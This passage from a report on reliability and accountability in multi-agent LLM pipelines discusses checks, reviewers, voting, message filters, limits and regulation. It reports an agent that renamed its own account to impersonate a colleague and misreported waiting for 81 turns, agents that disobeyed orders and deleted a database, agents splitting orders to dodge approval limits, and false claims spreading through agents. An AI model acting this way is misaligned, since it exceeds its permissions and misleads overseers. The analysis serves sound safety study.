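| Three readings and a vote | Stops it if two readers see the decimal point | Three times the reading | A scan too faint for most readers |
| Limits on access, spending and time | None, since the sender may send offers | Some good work stops too | Harm within the limits |
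| Human approval | Stops it if the person compares the price with the contract | Staff time | Approval out of habit |

### Fixed formats and programmatic tests

A fixed data format requires a component to pass on named fields of a set type instead of free text. If the discount must be a number between 0 and 100, software can reject an empty field before the calculator runs, but it will accept 25 even if that is the wrong discount. A programmatic test can also compare the content with other data. If last year's price was €58,500, the new offer is 23% lower, and a rule that holds back any change above 10% would stop it.

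These tests take little compute, and they are enough to catch some serious failures. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in the Who&When collection, a model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Wang and colleagues found these cases with a plain text search. A system could run a similar test before it delivers an answer.

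Tests can be wrong too. *Veritas* (2026) describes an audit of the official tests for three benchmarks of agent tasks. On one benchmark, the tests for 27 of 82 tasks accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one. On the other two, the tests accepted defective output on 6 of 66 and 3 of 70 tasks. The auditors counted a fault only after running a counterexample against the real test, so the true numbers may be higher. Benchmark designers take unusual care with their tests, so a company that writes a few rules alongside other work may do worse.

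### A second model as reviewer

A separate reviewer can find problems that a model overlooks in its own work. *ActuBench* (2026) describes a pipeline for writing actuarial exam questions in which a separate checker flagged about three in five drafts, far more than the drafting model flagged when it checked its own drafts. About three-quarters of the flagged drafts passed after one repair. However, a high flag rate does not prove that the flags were right.

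The reviewer also has to be good enough. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), one model answers, another reviews the answer, and the first can then revise it. A mid-tier reviewer from a different model family raised accuracy by 12 percentage points without turning any correct answer wrong. The weakest reviewer changed none of the 100 final answers and doubled the number of tokens used. A company that counted only the correct answers turned wrong would have given the weakest reviewer a perfect score.

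Models used as reviewers tend to accept too much. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of research on verifiers, cites one that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on mathematics problems. At those rates, a reviewer checking 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, would accept 34 wrong answers and reject 146 correct ones. Error rates vary between models. One specialised verifier in the survey accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of correct ones, while *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) reports that the small model Mistral-7B accepted about 71% of faulty work. A builder therefore has to measure a reviewer's error rates on the task it will be used for.

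Models accept their own mistakes more readily than other models' mistakes. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged their own and one another's wrong answers to questions about medical images. All six showed this bias, even after the analysis adjusted for how often each judge accepted wrong answers and how often each model's wrong answers were accepted.

This suggests using a different model as the reviewer, but the direct evidence is mixed. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude, with 150 errors planted in them. One review by a fresh Claude session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two Claude reviews found 42.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different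 one. A cheap Gemini model did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

The records behind Song's comparison are also imperfect. Song excluded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, and the other Claude reviews lack raw output. The two models plausibly did notice partly different errors, and Cursor saw the same with its reviewers, but even the mixed pair missed more than 40% of the errors.

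### How often models make the same mistakes

A reviewer adds little if it errs on the same cases as the component it checks. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

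Models from the same company shared more wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed. Better models may therefore make fewer errors but share more of those that remain. When models graded other models, each judge overrated those weaker than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated stronger models because it marked down correct answers to questions it would have gotten wrong. A cheaper, weaker model used to review a stronger one is therefore likely to reject some of the stronger model's best answers.

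The 60% figure leaves out how often the second model errs when the first does. For that one needs the correlation between their errors, φ, which is 0 when errors are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide. If both models err at rate p, the second errs in a share

p + φ(1 − p)

of the cases where the first is wrong. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average φ of 0.39 among nine models from seven families. With p = 10%, the second model would then be wrong in 45% of the cases it is supposed to catch, not 10%. It would still raise an alarm when its wrong answer differed from the first model's. The correlation also comes from judging whether one sentence follows from another, often in cases where people disagree, so it may be lower for reading a contract.

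How often models make the same errors varies by task. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among people. The choice of which models to pair can matter as much as the task. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared four pairs of models on hard science questions. When at least one model in a pair was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer 46.5% of the time in one pair and 2.1% in another. A company can make the same comparison on its own old contracts before it chooses a reviewer.

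### Repeated runs with voting

Voting works well when errors are independent, as the earlier calculation with three readers showed. Kohli converts correlation into a number of effective votes:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges whose errors have a correlation of φ = 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

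*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern among 15 models. Their majority vote scored 84.3% and the best single model scored 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. Both comparisons slightly favor the single model, because the researchers picked the best one after seeing the scores.

Adding more voters soon stops helping. By the formula, a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1 are only as useful as about ten independent ones. *Odds Law* (2026) also proves that as a committee grows, its error rate approaches the share of cases in which a common cause makes each voter more likely to be wrong than right. If 2% of the lift company's scans are so faint that most readers miss the decimal point, adding readers will not bring the error rate below 2%.

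A split vote is still a useful warning. The company could send an offer only when all three readings agree and pass the other cases to a person. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows how to use measured errors to choose the number of votes required when a wrong approval is worse than a wrong rejection.

### The Six Sigma Agent

*The Six Sigma Agent*, published by Lyzr Research in January 2026, makes a much stronger claim for voting. Its system breaks a task into small actions and runs each one on five cheap models. Software groups the answers that mean the same thing and picks the largest group. If the vote is too close, the system adds voters, up to 13. The paper reports 3.4 errors per million actions using models that each err 5% of the time, and says this costs 80% less than using expensive models.

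The figure of 3.4 errors per million appears to be calculated rather than counted. According to the appendix, the error rates "follow directly from the binomial probability formula", which assumes independent errors. The paper does not say how many actions were checked. Showing a rate of 3.4 per million by counting would take roughly 880,000 actions without a mistake. For 13 voters, the formula gives about 1.0 per million. The 3.4 figure is the target of the manufacturing standard that the system is named after.

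The paper's own theorem on correlated errors undermines the claim. It limits the error rate to

(1 − ρ) × P_independent + ρ × p

where ρ is the correlation, p is one model's error rate and P_independent is the error rate of the vote with independent errors. The paper puts ρ at about 0.08 for models from different families. With p = 5%, the second term alone is 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million. More voters shrink only the first term.

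The paper nevertheless concludes that the design tolerates correlations up to 0.99. This seems to be an algebra error, because the formula it uses gives the minimum independence the system needs, not the maximum correlation it can tolerate. Solving the theorem for 13 voters gives a maximum correlation of about 0.00005.

The stopping rule can accept a wrong answer even if the models' errors are independent. On about 30 in every million yes-or-no questions, at least four of the first five models will be wrong, and the system will accept the wrong answer as a clear majority without calling more models.

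Voting may still be worthwhile. The theorem implies that five voters cut the error rate from 5% to about 0.5% at a correlation of 0.08, and to about 2% at Kohli's 0.39.

### A filter on the messages between agents

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, follow a single false claim through a group of agents. In their model, s_i(t) is the probability that agent i relies on the claim in round t:

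s_i(t + 1) = (1 − δ)s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − ∏(1 − βs_j(t))]

The product covers every agent j whose messages agent i reads. β is the chance that the claim passes along one link, and δ is the chance that an agent drops it in a given round. The first term covers agents that keep the claim, and the second covers those that newly accept it. In a group where every agent reads every other, the researchers estimated β at 0.37, so an agent accepts the claim 37% of the time after reading it in one message and 1 − 0.63⁴ = 84% of the time after reading it in four.

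The researchers use this to derive a warning sign, which is that a claim should spread at first if βρ(A) > δ. Here ρ(A), the largest eigenvalue of the table of links, measures how strongly messages feed back into the group. The rule fails for a one-way chain, which has no feedback and so has a ρ(A) of zero. It predicts that a claim won't spread there, but the claim reached about 92% of the agents in the test chain. The researchers call the rule a heuristic, not a calibrated prediction.

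The full model matched the observed spread closely, but the test was easy. The model had two adjustable numbers, and the test used only five agents, five rounds, and a meaningless code word in place of an error. On records of deliberate attacks, the model was typically off by about 17 percentage points.

Xie and colleagues tested six popular frameworks by planting a plausible but outdated statement in the first agent's instructions. In five of them, every agent ended up relying on the statement, and in the sixth, 89% did. Some of these teams had a reviewer, but it did not stop the spread. In the two frameworks with an orchestrator, a false claim that started with the orchestrator reached every agent, while one that started with a worker reached only 10% to 16% of them.

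Planting an error in an agent's instructions is a severe test because agents are supposed to follow their instructions. When the researchers instead put a plainly worded false claim in the ordinary input, it reached the final result in at most 12% of runs in nearly every setting, though the rate was 47% in one. When they made the claim sound official or urgent, it succeeded in 77% to 100% of runs in five frameworks and 32% to 52% in the sixth.

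The filter sits between the agents and leaves the links between them unchanged. It splits each message into claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It passes claims that follow from the record and returns those that contradict it to the sender, with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite the message. After a fixed number of failed rewrites, it deletes the contradicted claim and passes on the rest of the message. The filter has three settings for the remaining claims, which are uncertain. The fast setting passes them on with a warning label, the balanced setting looks up those from influential agents, and the strict setting looks up all of them.

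| Check | Result free of the false claim | Free of it and usable | Tokens per usable result | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own work | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| AGrail, which judges whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Filter, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Filter, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Filter, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

The paper's figure for preventing final spread, "at least 89%" of runs, is the fast setting's average over three frameworks and three wordings of the false claim. The worst single combination was 58%. The third column matters because a check can keep the false claim out by leaving no usable result, as AGrail often did.

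The most useful findings probably come from removing parts of the filter. With no filter, 2.2% of results were free of the claim. A filter that examined every claim but could not block any raised this to 3.1%, while using almost five times as many tokens. A filter that did not split messages into single claims raised it to 40%, though this figure varied widely between runs.

These results mostly concern deliberate deception, since plainly worded errors seldom spread even without the filter. The filter also checked claims against a knowledge base that the researchers built, which may be more complete than a company's records. In the contract pipeline, "25%" would be the first claim about the discount, so no confirmed claim would contradict it. The fast setting would pass it on with a label, and the strict setting would catch it only if the old invoices were in the knowledge base.

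### Limits on access, spending and time

Limits on an agent's permissions and time restrict what a wrong decision can do, though they don't detect the error. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Without administrator rights, it could not have changed the account from the administration page, and a time limit would have ended the wait, but neither limit would have got the question to the right person.

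A limit on running time also needs a rule for what happens when the system reaches it. Meng and Zhang's system releases its fifth answer unverified, but marking the work as unfinished would be safer. Wang and colleagues estimate that returning to a saved state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs, and that in 56 the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again.

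Limits on what an action contains can catch more errors than limits on which tools a model can use. Huang describes a Google DeepMind proposal to attach a specification to each handoff, derived from the task, of what the recipient is allowed to do. The lift company's sender could be allowed to e-mail one offer to one customer, at a price within 10% of last year's. The €45,000 offer would then go to a person. A tight limit will also stop some genuine discounts.

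### Human approval

Huang argues that a person can approve every operation and still not have authorised the result. People describe a task in ordinary language, but the software asks permission for single operations, such as running a command, and the harm appears in the combined result. A log may contain 47 approvals without showing what the operations do together. A manager at the lift company could approve reading the contract, calculating the price and sending the e-mail without learning that the price had fallen by €13,500.

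The argument is logically sound, but Huang's cases illustrate it poorly. Lemkin had forbidden changes to his database, and the researcher at Meta had told her agent to wait for her agreement. Both agents disobeyed these instructions, so neither person had approved the steps one by one.

Huang proposes approving the intended outcome first. This is easy for a renewal offer, where the request could list the old price, the new price and the relevant line of the contract. It is harder for open-ended research, because nobody can specify the result in advance. The DeepMind proposal would allow a task to be assigned only if software can verify its outcome, which would rule out much of what people use agents for.

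People may also approve frequent requests with less and less care. This seems likely, but Huang doesn't measure it. Pan and colleagues recorded whether companies used human evaluation, but not how thoroughly people did it. So the evidence doesn't show how many requests a person can review before they start approving them without really checking.

A company can at least ask a person to check less often. If the lift company has 400 renewals and it takes three minutes to compare each one properly with the contract, checking them all takes 20 hours. If a price test passes 380 and holds back 20 for the person to check, the comparisons take one hour, but the person would miss any wrong price that the test had passed.

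### When safe parts do harm together

A system can still cause harm when all these checks work as intended. Suppose one component can read confidential prices but cannot send e-mail, and another can send e-mail but has no access to the prices. Neither can leak the prices alone, but if the first includes them in a message to the second, the second can e-mail them to outsiders.

Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* that most safety measures assume one model answering one person. When models read each other's output, small deviations can feed back and grow, so models that behave well individually may still fail as a group. They expect the danger to depend on which agents can message each other, how well people can follow the messages, and how much the agents' aims diverge. They argue that past some boundary, correcting individual agents no longer restores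 the system. They also warn that supervising models may miss the same problems as the models they supervise.

The paper contains no experiments, describes its list of risks as "conceptual and preliminary", and leaves the testing to later work. Other work supports parts of its argument. Xie and colleagues' tests show a false claim spreading through agents that are otherwise working normally, and the measurements of correlated errors support the warning about supervisors. The paper also cites simulated markets in which agents that behaved well individually settled on prices above the competitive level. The boundary beyond which correction fails and the proposed remedy, "Institutional AI", are both still hypotheses. Under that remedy, agents would enforce and revise shared rules themselves.

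A company can test its system as a whole without accepting the whole theory. The lift company could plant wrong discounts in old contracts, run the complete pipeline with a dummy mailbox and count the wrong offers that arrive. This would measure how well the checks work together against errors the company has thought of, but it would not reveal a leak of confidential prices unless someone also looked for one.

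## Who is responsible when the parts belong to different parties?

Most of what governments have published about interacting agents is advice. The main binding duty is in the EU's AI Act and covers only high-risk systems. For an ordinary business pipeline, who pays for a mistake depends largely on contracts and general law, and the party that pays may not be the one that could have prevented the mistake.

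### Five parties and one wrong price

Suppose the lift company bought its contract pipeline from a software firm, which built it with another supplier's toolkit and rents the models from an AI company.

| Party | Can know | Can control |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How often the model misreads scans in general | The model, and when it changes |
| Toolkit supplier | Faults and default settings in its own software | Those defaults, such as what the system logs |
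| Software firm that assembles the system | Which component receives what | Whether the reviewer sees the scan |
| Lift company that runs it | Last year's price, and the contract itself | Price limits, human approval, whether to use the system at all |
| Customer | The offer | Whether to question or accept it |

The lift company harms itself with the €45,000 offer. If the reader had instead turned 2.5% into 0.25%, the price would have been €59,850, and the customer would have paid €1,350 a year too much.

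The software firm could most easily have prevented either error, because it decided that the reviewer would not see the scan. But it doesn't have last year's invoices, which the lift company has. The model developer may know that its model has trouble reading faint decimal points, but not that anyone uses it to set prices. Each of the three can truthfully say that someone else could have caught the mistake.

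*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) advises organisations to assign accountability before anything fails, for example to the system's owner or to whoever approves its actions. This seems sensible, because an organisation may never find the component that caused a failure.

Even when an investigator finds the faulty agent, nobody may be answerable for it. Several people may share the account the agent uses, or the agent may serve many people without recording whose request it was handling. Reid and colleagues say that mature standards already exist for linking each agent to a named owner, but companies may still be far from using them. Legal 500's *Governing The Agents We Build And Defending Against The Ones We Don’t* (2026) reports a discussion among chief lawyers, most of whom thought that even listing all their companies' agents was difficult.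 Some agents come inside suppliers' products, and employees build others without telling anyone.

### Testing a system that one organisation runs

An organisation that controls all its agents can at least test them together. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) offer a method for this in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. They work at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, and Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources supported the work.

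They list six ways in which such systems fail:

- An error by one agent cascades through the others.
- Agents misunderstand each other or lose information.
- Agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs.
- Agents fall in with a confident colleague who is wrong.
- An agent misjudges what the others know or are about to do.
- Agents with different targets work against each other.

Earlier experiments cover most of these, but the last one is less familiar. In an invented example, one of a retailer's agents has to keep products in stock, and another has to limit the money tied up in inventory. The second agent starts requiring the finance chief's approval for orders above $10,000, so the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents are pursuing their own targets, but the company loses its bulk discounts.

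The method tests the system in four stages, each with more exposure to real harm than the last. The lift company would start with simulations on simplified, made-up contracts, then run the complete pipeline in isolation on realistic ones. Next, it would run a pilot with a few real customers and a person checking every offer. In the final stage, it would use the system fully and keep monitoring it. If the results of two stages disagree, the company should find out why before going further. Reid and colleagues warn that the extra supervision in a pilot can hide problems that appear once the supervisors leave.

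Because simulations leave things out, they suggest multiplying the failure rate seen in simulation, p, by a safety factor, n:

estimated failure rate in use = p × n

If 1% of simulated offers are wrong and the company chooses a factor of 3, it should expect 3% of offers to be wrong in use. The factor is a judgement about how realistic the simulation is. The formula works only for low failure rates, since a rate of 40% would give 120%. It also gives zero whenever the simulation shows no failures, which can easily happen when failures are rare. For rare failures, Reid and colleagues recommend planting faults and attacking the system instead of repeating ordinary runs.

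The institute acknowledges that the field has "emerging principles but no mature standards". Its method helps an organisation identify failures and estimate how likely they are, but doesn't cover how much harm they would do or whether the risk is acceptable. It also excludes agents that belong to other parties. The institute's 2026 report still lists the testing of multi-agent systems as an open problem and describes a wide gap between what organisations test and what happens in use. The two reports aren't independent, since the institute wrote both, but it has little reason to disparage its own method.

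### When the customer has an agent too

If the customer's purchasing agent, rather than a person, receives the renewal offer, the lift company is dealing with an agent it doesn't govern, perhaps without knowing it. The 2026 report by Reid and colleagues covers this case and sorts systems by the rules that all the interacting agents have in common. One organisation may govern every agent, several may agree to shared rules, or there may be no common authority, as on the open internet.

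Shared rules can settle who is liable, how to resolve disputes and what requirements each participant's agents must meet. Suppose the lift company's agent quotes prices without tax and the customer's agent reads them as including tax. Both can fill in a "price" field correctly and still disagree about what the customer owes. Shared rules can define "price" in advance and establish whose interpretation counts in a dispute. Otherwise each company can insist that its own agent was right.

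Mistakes are also harder to reverse. If the purchasing agent accepts the €45,000 offer within seconds, the lift company may need the customer's cooperation or a lawyer to undo the deal. Each company can see only its own logs, so neither can trace the error from start to finish. An agreement between the companies can require joint tests, and a shared platform can record the messages.

Without an agreement, each company has to treat the other's agent as untrusted and check everything it sends. The lift company could refuse to let any agent make a contract, but then the customer gains little from using an agent.

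Systems whose agents belong to different parties are mostly still to come. Reid and colleagues consulted people at marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that few organisations deliberately build systems of connected agents. Walmart uses agents to negotiate with suppliers, but people still negotiate for the suppliers.

### The EU's duty to report serious incidents

*Article 73* of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. 2B Advice's *Serious AI incidents* (2025) says these include deaths, serious harm to health and significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers have between two and 15 days to report, depending on the incident, according to the law firm Jones Walker. A wrong renewal price would almost certainly not count as a serious incident, but a failure in an AI system that controlled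 a lift's brakes might.

The incident-reporting duty in Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. They postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so it may have little practical effect before those dates, even if its own starting date has not moved.

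In September 2025 the European Commission published draft guidelines on the duty to report incidents, along with a reporting form. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) criticised the draft for treating an incident as a single event caused by one system. They had made the same point in the official consultation. Their objections apply to the final version only where it keeps the wording they criticised.

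In Germany's fuel market, for example, pricing algorithms reacted to each other and prices rose without any agreement between the sellers. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading systems reacted to each other and share prices collapsed within minutes. Neither example involves language models, but both show how algorithms can cause harm together even if each works as designed, in which case no provider has a malfunction to report.

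The criticism is weaker for a pipeline that one firm sells as a product. The Act defines an AI system broadly, so five components sold together would probably count as one system. It also covers incidents that lead to harm "directly or indirectly", which could include an error that passes through several components. The gap is more serious when the systems come from different providers and no provider can see the whole chain.

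Fernández Ashman and colleagues want the guidelines to cover interactions between systems and harm that builds up over many events. They also want users, researchers and whistleblowers to be able to report incidents. Outside reports look like the most practical of these ideas, because a customer or researcher may notice a pattern that no single provider can see. Cumulative harm is harder to fit into a reporting system with deadlines of a few days, because someone has to decide which day the incident happened.

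They also describe the Commission's guidelines as legally binding, but the binding duty is in the Act, and the guidelines explain how to comply with it.

### Advice from other governments

Outside the EU, the most direct government-backed document on interacting agents is Reid and colleagues' report of August 2026. GovTechReview's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026) describes it as the first publication of the Australian AI Safety Institute. The report is not binding and makes no policy recommendations. According to a disclaimer, publishing it does not commit the government to any course of action.

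Reid and colleagues cite other official guidance from 2026, including a framework from Singapore's regulator IMDA and joint advice from Australia's cyber-security agency and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. They also cite a catalogue of security risks from OWASP, a non-profit whose security guidance is widely used.

| Document | Interacting agents | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Not mentioned separately in the duty to report | Yes, for providers of high-risk systems |
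| Australia, 2025 method | Within one organisation | No |
| Australia, 2026 report | Within and between organisations | No |
| Singapore, 2026 framework | Mainly single agents | No |
| Five Eyes, 2026 advice | Mainly single agents | No |
| OWASP, 2026 list | Mainly single agents, with some risks from delegation | No |

The description "mainly single agents" follows Reid and colleagues, who list these documents as guidance on single agents but also cite Singapore's framework on tracing data as it passes between agents. The Gradient Institute says existing guidance typically deals with single agents, though it has an interest in presenting its own report as new.

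The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific assessment backed by more than 30 countries, found that interactions between agents add risks, but the report doesn't create any duties. SIPRI, an independent peace research institute in Stockholm, has urged governments to respond to these risks quickly.

### Outlawing large swarms

Tom Davenport, who co-wrote a book about agents, argues in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (2026) that large swarms of agents should be outlawed, though he accepts small groups. He argues that agents behave well only if a person supervises them, and that people can supervise "perhaps fewer than ten". Above that number, he thinks, nobody can keep track of what the agents are doing, and the potential for harm grows.

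He is clearly right about the largest swarms. During OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, the agents sent an average of eight or nine messages a second, too many for anyone to follow. A numerical limit is also easier to write into law than a duty to supervise "adequately".

But the number of agents is a poor measure of danger. A single agent deleted Lemkin's database. Davenport's legal limit of ten would allow the contract pipeline, which has only five components, but would stop the lift company from running a separate agent for each of its 400 independent renewals. Davenport gives no measurements to support the figure of ten, and the agents' speed probably matters more than their number. If ten agents each take one action a minute and a person needs three minutes to check each action, every hour of running creates 30 hours of checking. If a hundred agents each request approval once a day, checking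 the requests at the same rate takes five hours a day.

Lawmakers would also have to define a swarm. A ban on connected agents might have missed the ones that attacked Hugging Face, since each was nominally working alone. Banning anyone from running more than ten agents would have covered them, but it would also apply to a company with eleven unrelated chatbots.

A ban also wouldn't stop people who ignore the law. Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst write in *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy* that "we cannot ban our way out" of swarms that spread misinformation. Their point is about malicious operators and has little bearing on companies, which mostly obey bans.

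A more flexible version of Davenport's idea would limit the work to what people can really check. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum load for each reviewer and planting known errors to see how many the reviewer catches. If the load gets too high, the organisation would slow the system, pause less important agents or add reviewers. They also suggest capping how many further agents an agent can start. A regulator would find this approach harder to enforce than a fixed number, but it addresses the problem Davenport describes.

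### Making the assembler responsible

Another option is to place the main duty on whoever assembles the system. The assembler decides what information each component receives, which tools it can use and where the checks go. Only the assembler can test the whole design before customers use it, unless the lift company has the skills to do so.

But the assembler would then be responsible for parts it can't inspect or control. If the model developer changes the reader's model, the pipeline may start to fail even though the software firm has changed nothing. The lift company may switch off the human approval step that the software firm recommended. A small firm that is liable for all of this might stop selling such systems, or charge so much that customers build worse ones themselves.

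Separate duties for the other parties would meet much of this objection. The model developer could be required to announce changes and let customers stay on an old version for a while. The lift company could be required to keep the recommended checks in place and report errors it finds. The software firm would then be responsible for its design and for retesting the system after an announced change. These duties still don't cover systems that agents form by themselves, because nobody assembled them. The organisation that runs the agents is the obvious party to hold responsible, since it gave them their access and can stop them.

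### Relying on tests and contracts

Companies can also rely on testing and contracts, as they mostly do now. This needs no new law, and the parties can adapt the terms to the system. Legal 500 lists limits on liability, clauses in which a supplier agrees to cover certain losses, and rights to audit the supplier and obtain its cooperation. The audit and cooperation rights matter a great deal in multi-LLM systems, because without them the lift company may never see the logs it needs to prove its case.

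A promise to cover losses moves the cost of a mistake to the supplier, but a limit on liability moves most of it back. Suppose 1% of offers are €13,500 too low, and the software firm's contract limits its liability to €1,000 for each. The errors cost an average of €135 per offer, of which the firm pays €10. A check that stops these errors for €20 per offer is worthwhile overall, but the firm would lose money by adding it. The lift company could offer to pay for the check if it knew that the reviewer could not see the scan.

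Insurance may not fill the gap. Fernández Ashman and colleagues reported in January 2026 that three insurers were seeking to exclude liabilities arising from AI's systemic risks. According to Legal 500's November account, many policies neither expressly cover nor exclude AI losses, so the outcome depends on how the parties describe the claim afterwards. It can also be unclear who acted. In a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity over an AI shopping agent, it is still unsettled whether the user or the agent is "accessing" Amazon's system. An appeals court cancelled a preliminary order in the case in August 2026.

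Testing has the limits that Reid and colleagues describe, and a contract mainly protects those who signed it. The customer who overpays by €1,350 a year did not sign the agreement between the lift company and the software firm. The customer can complain to the lift company, but only after noticing that 0.25% should have been 2.5%.
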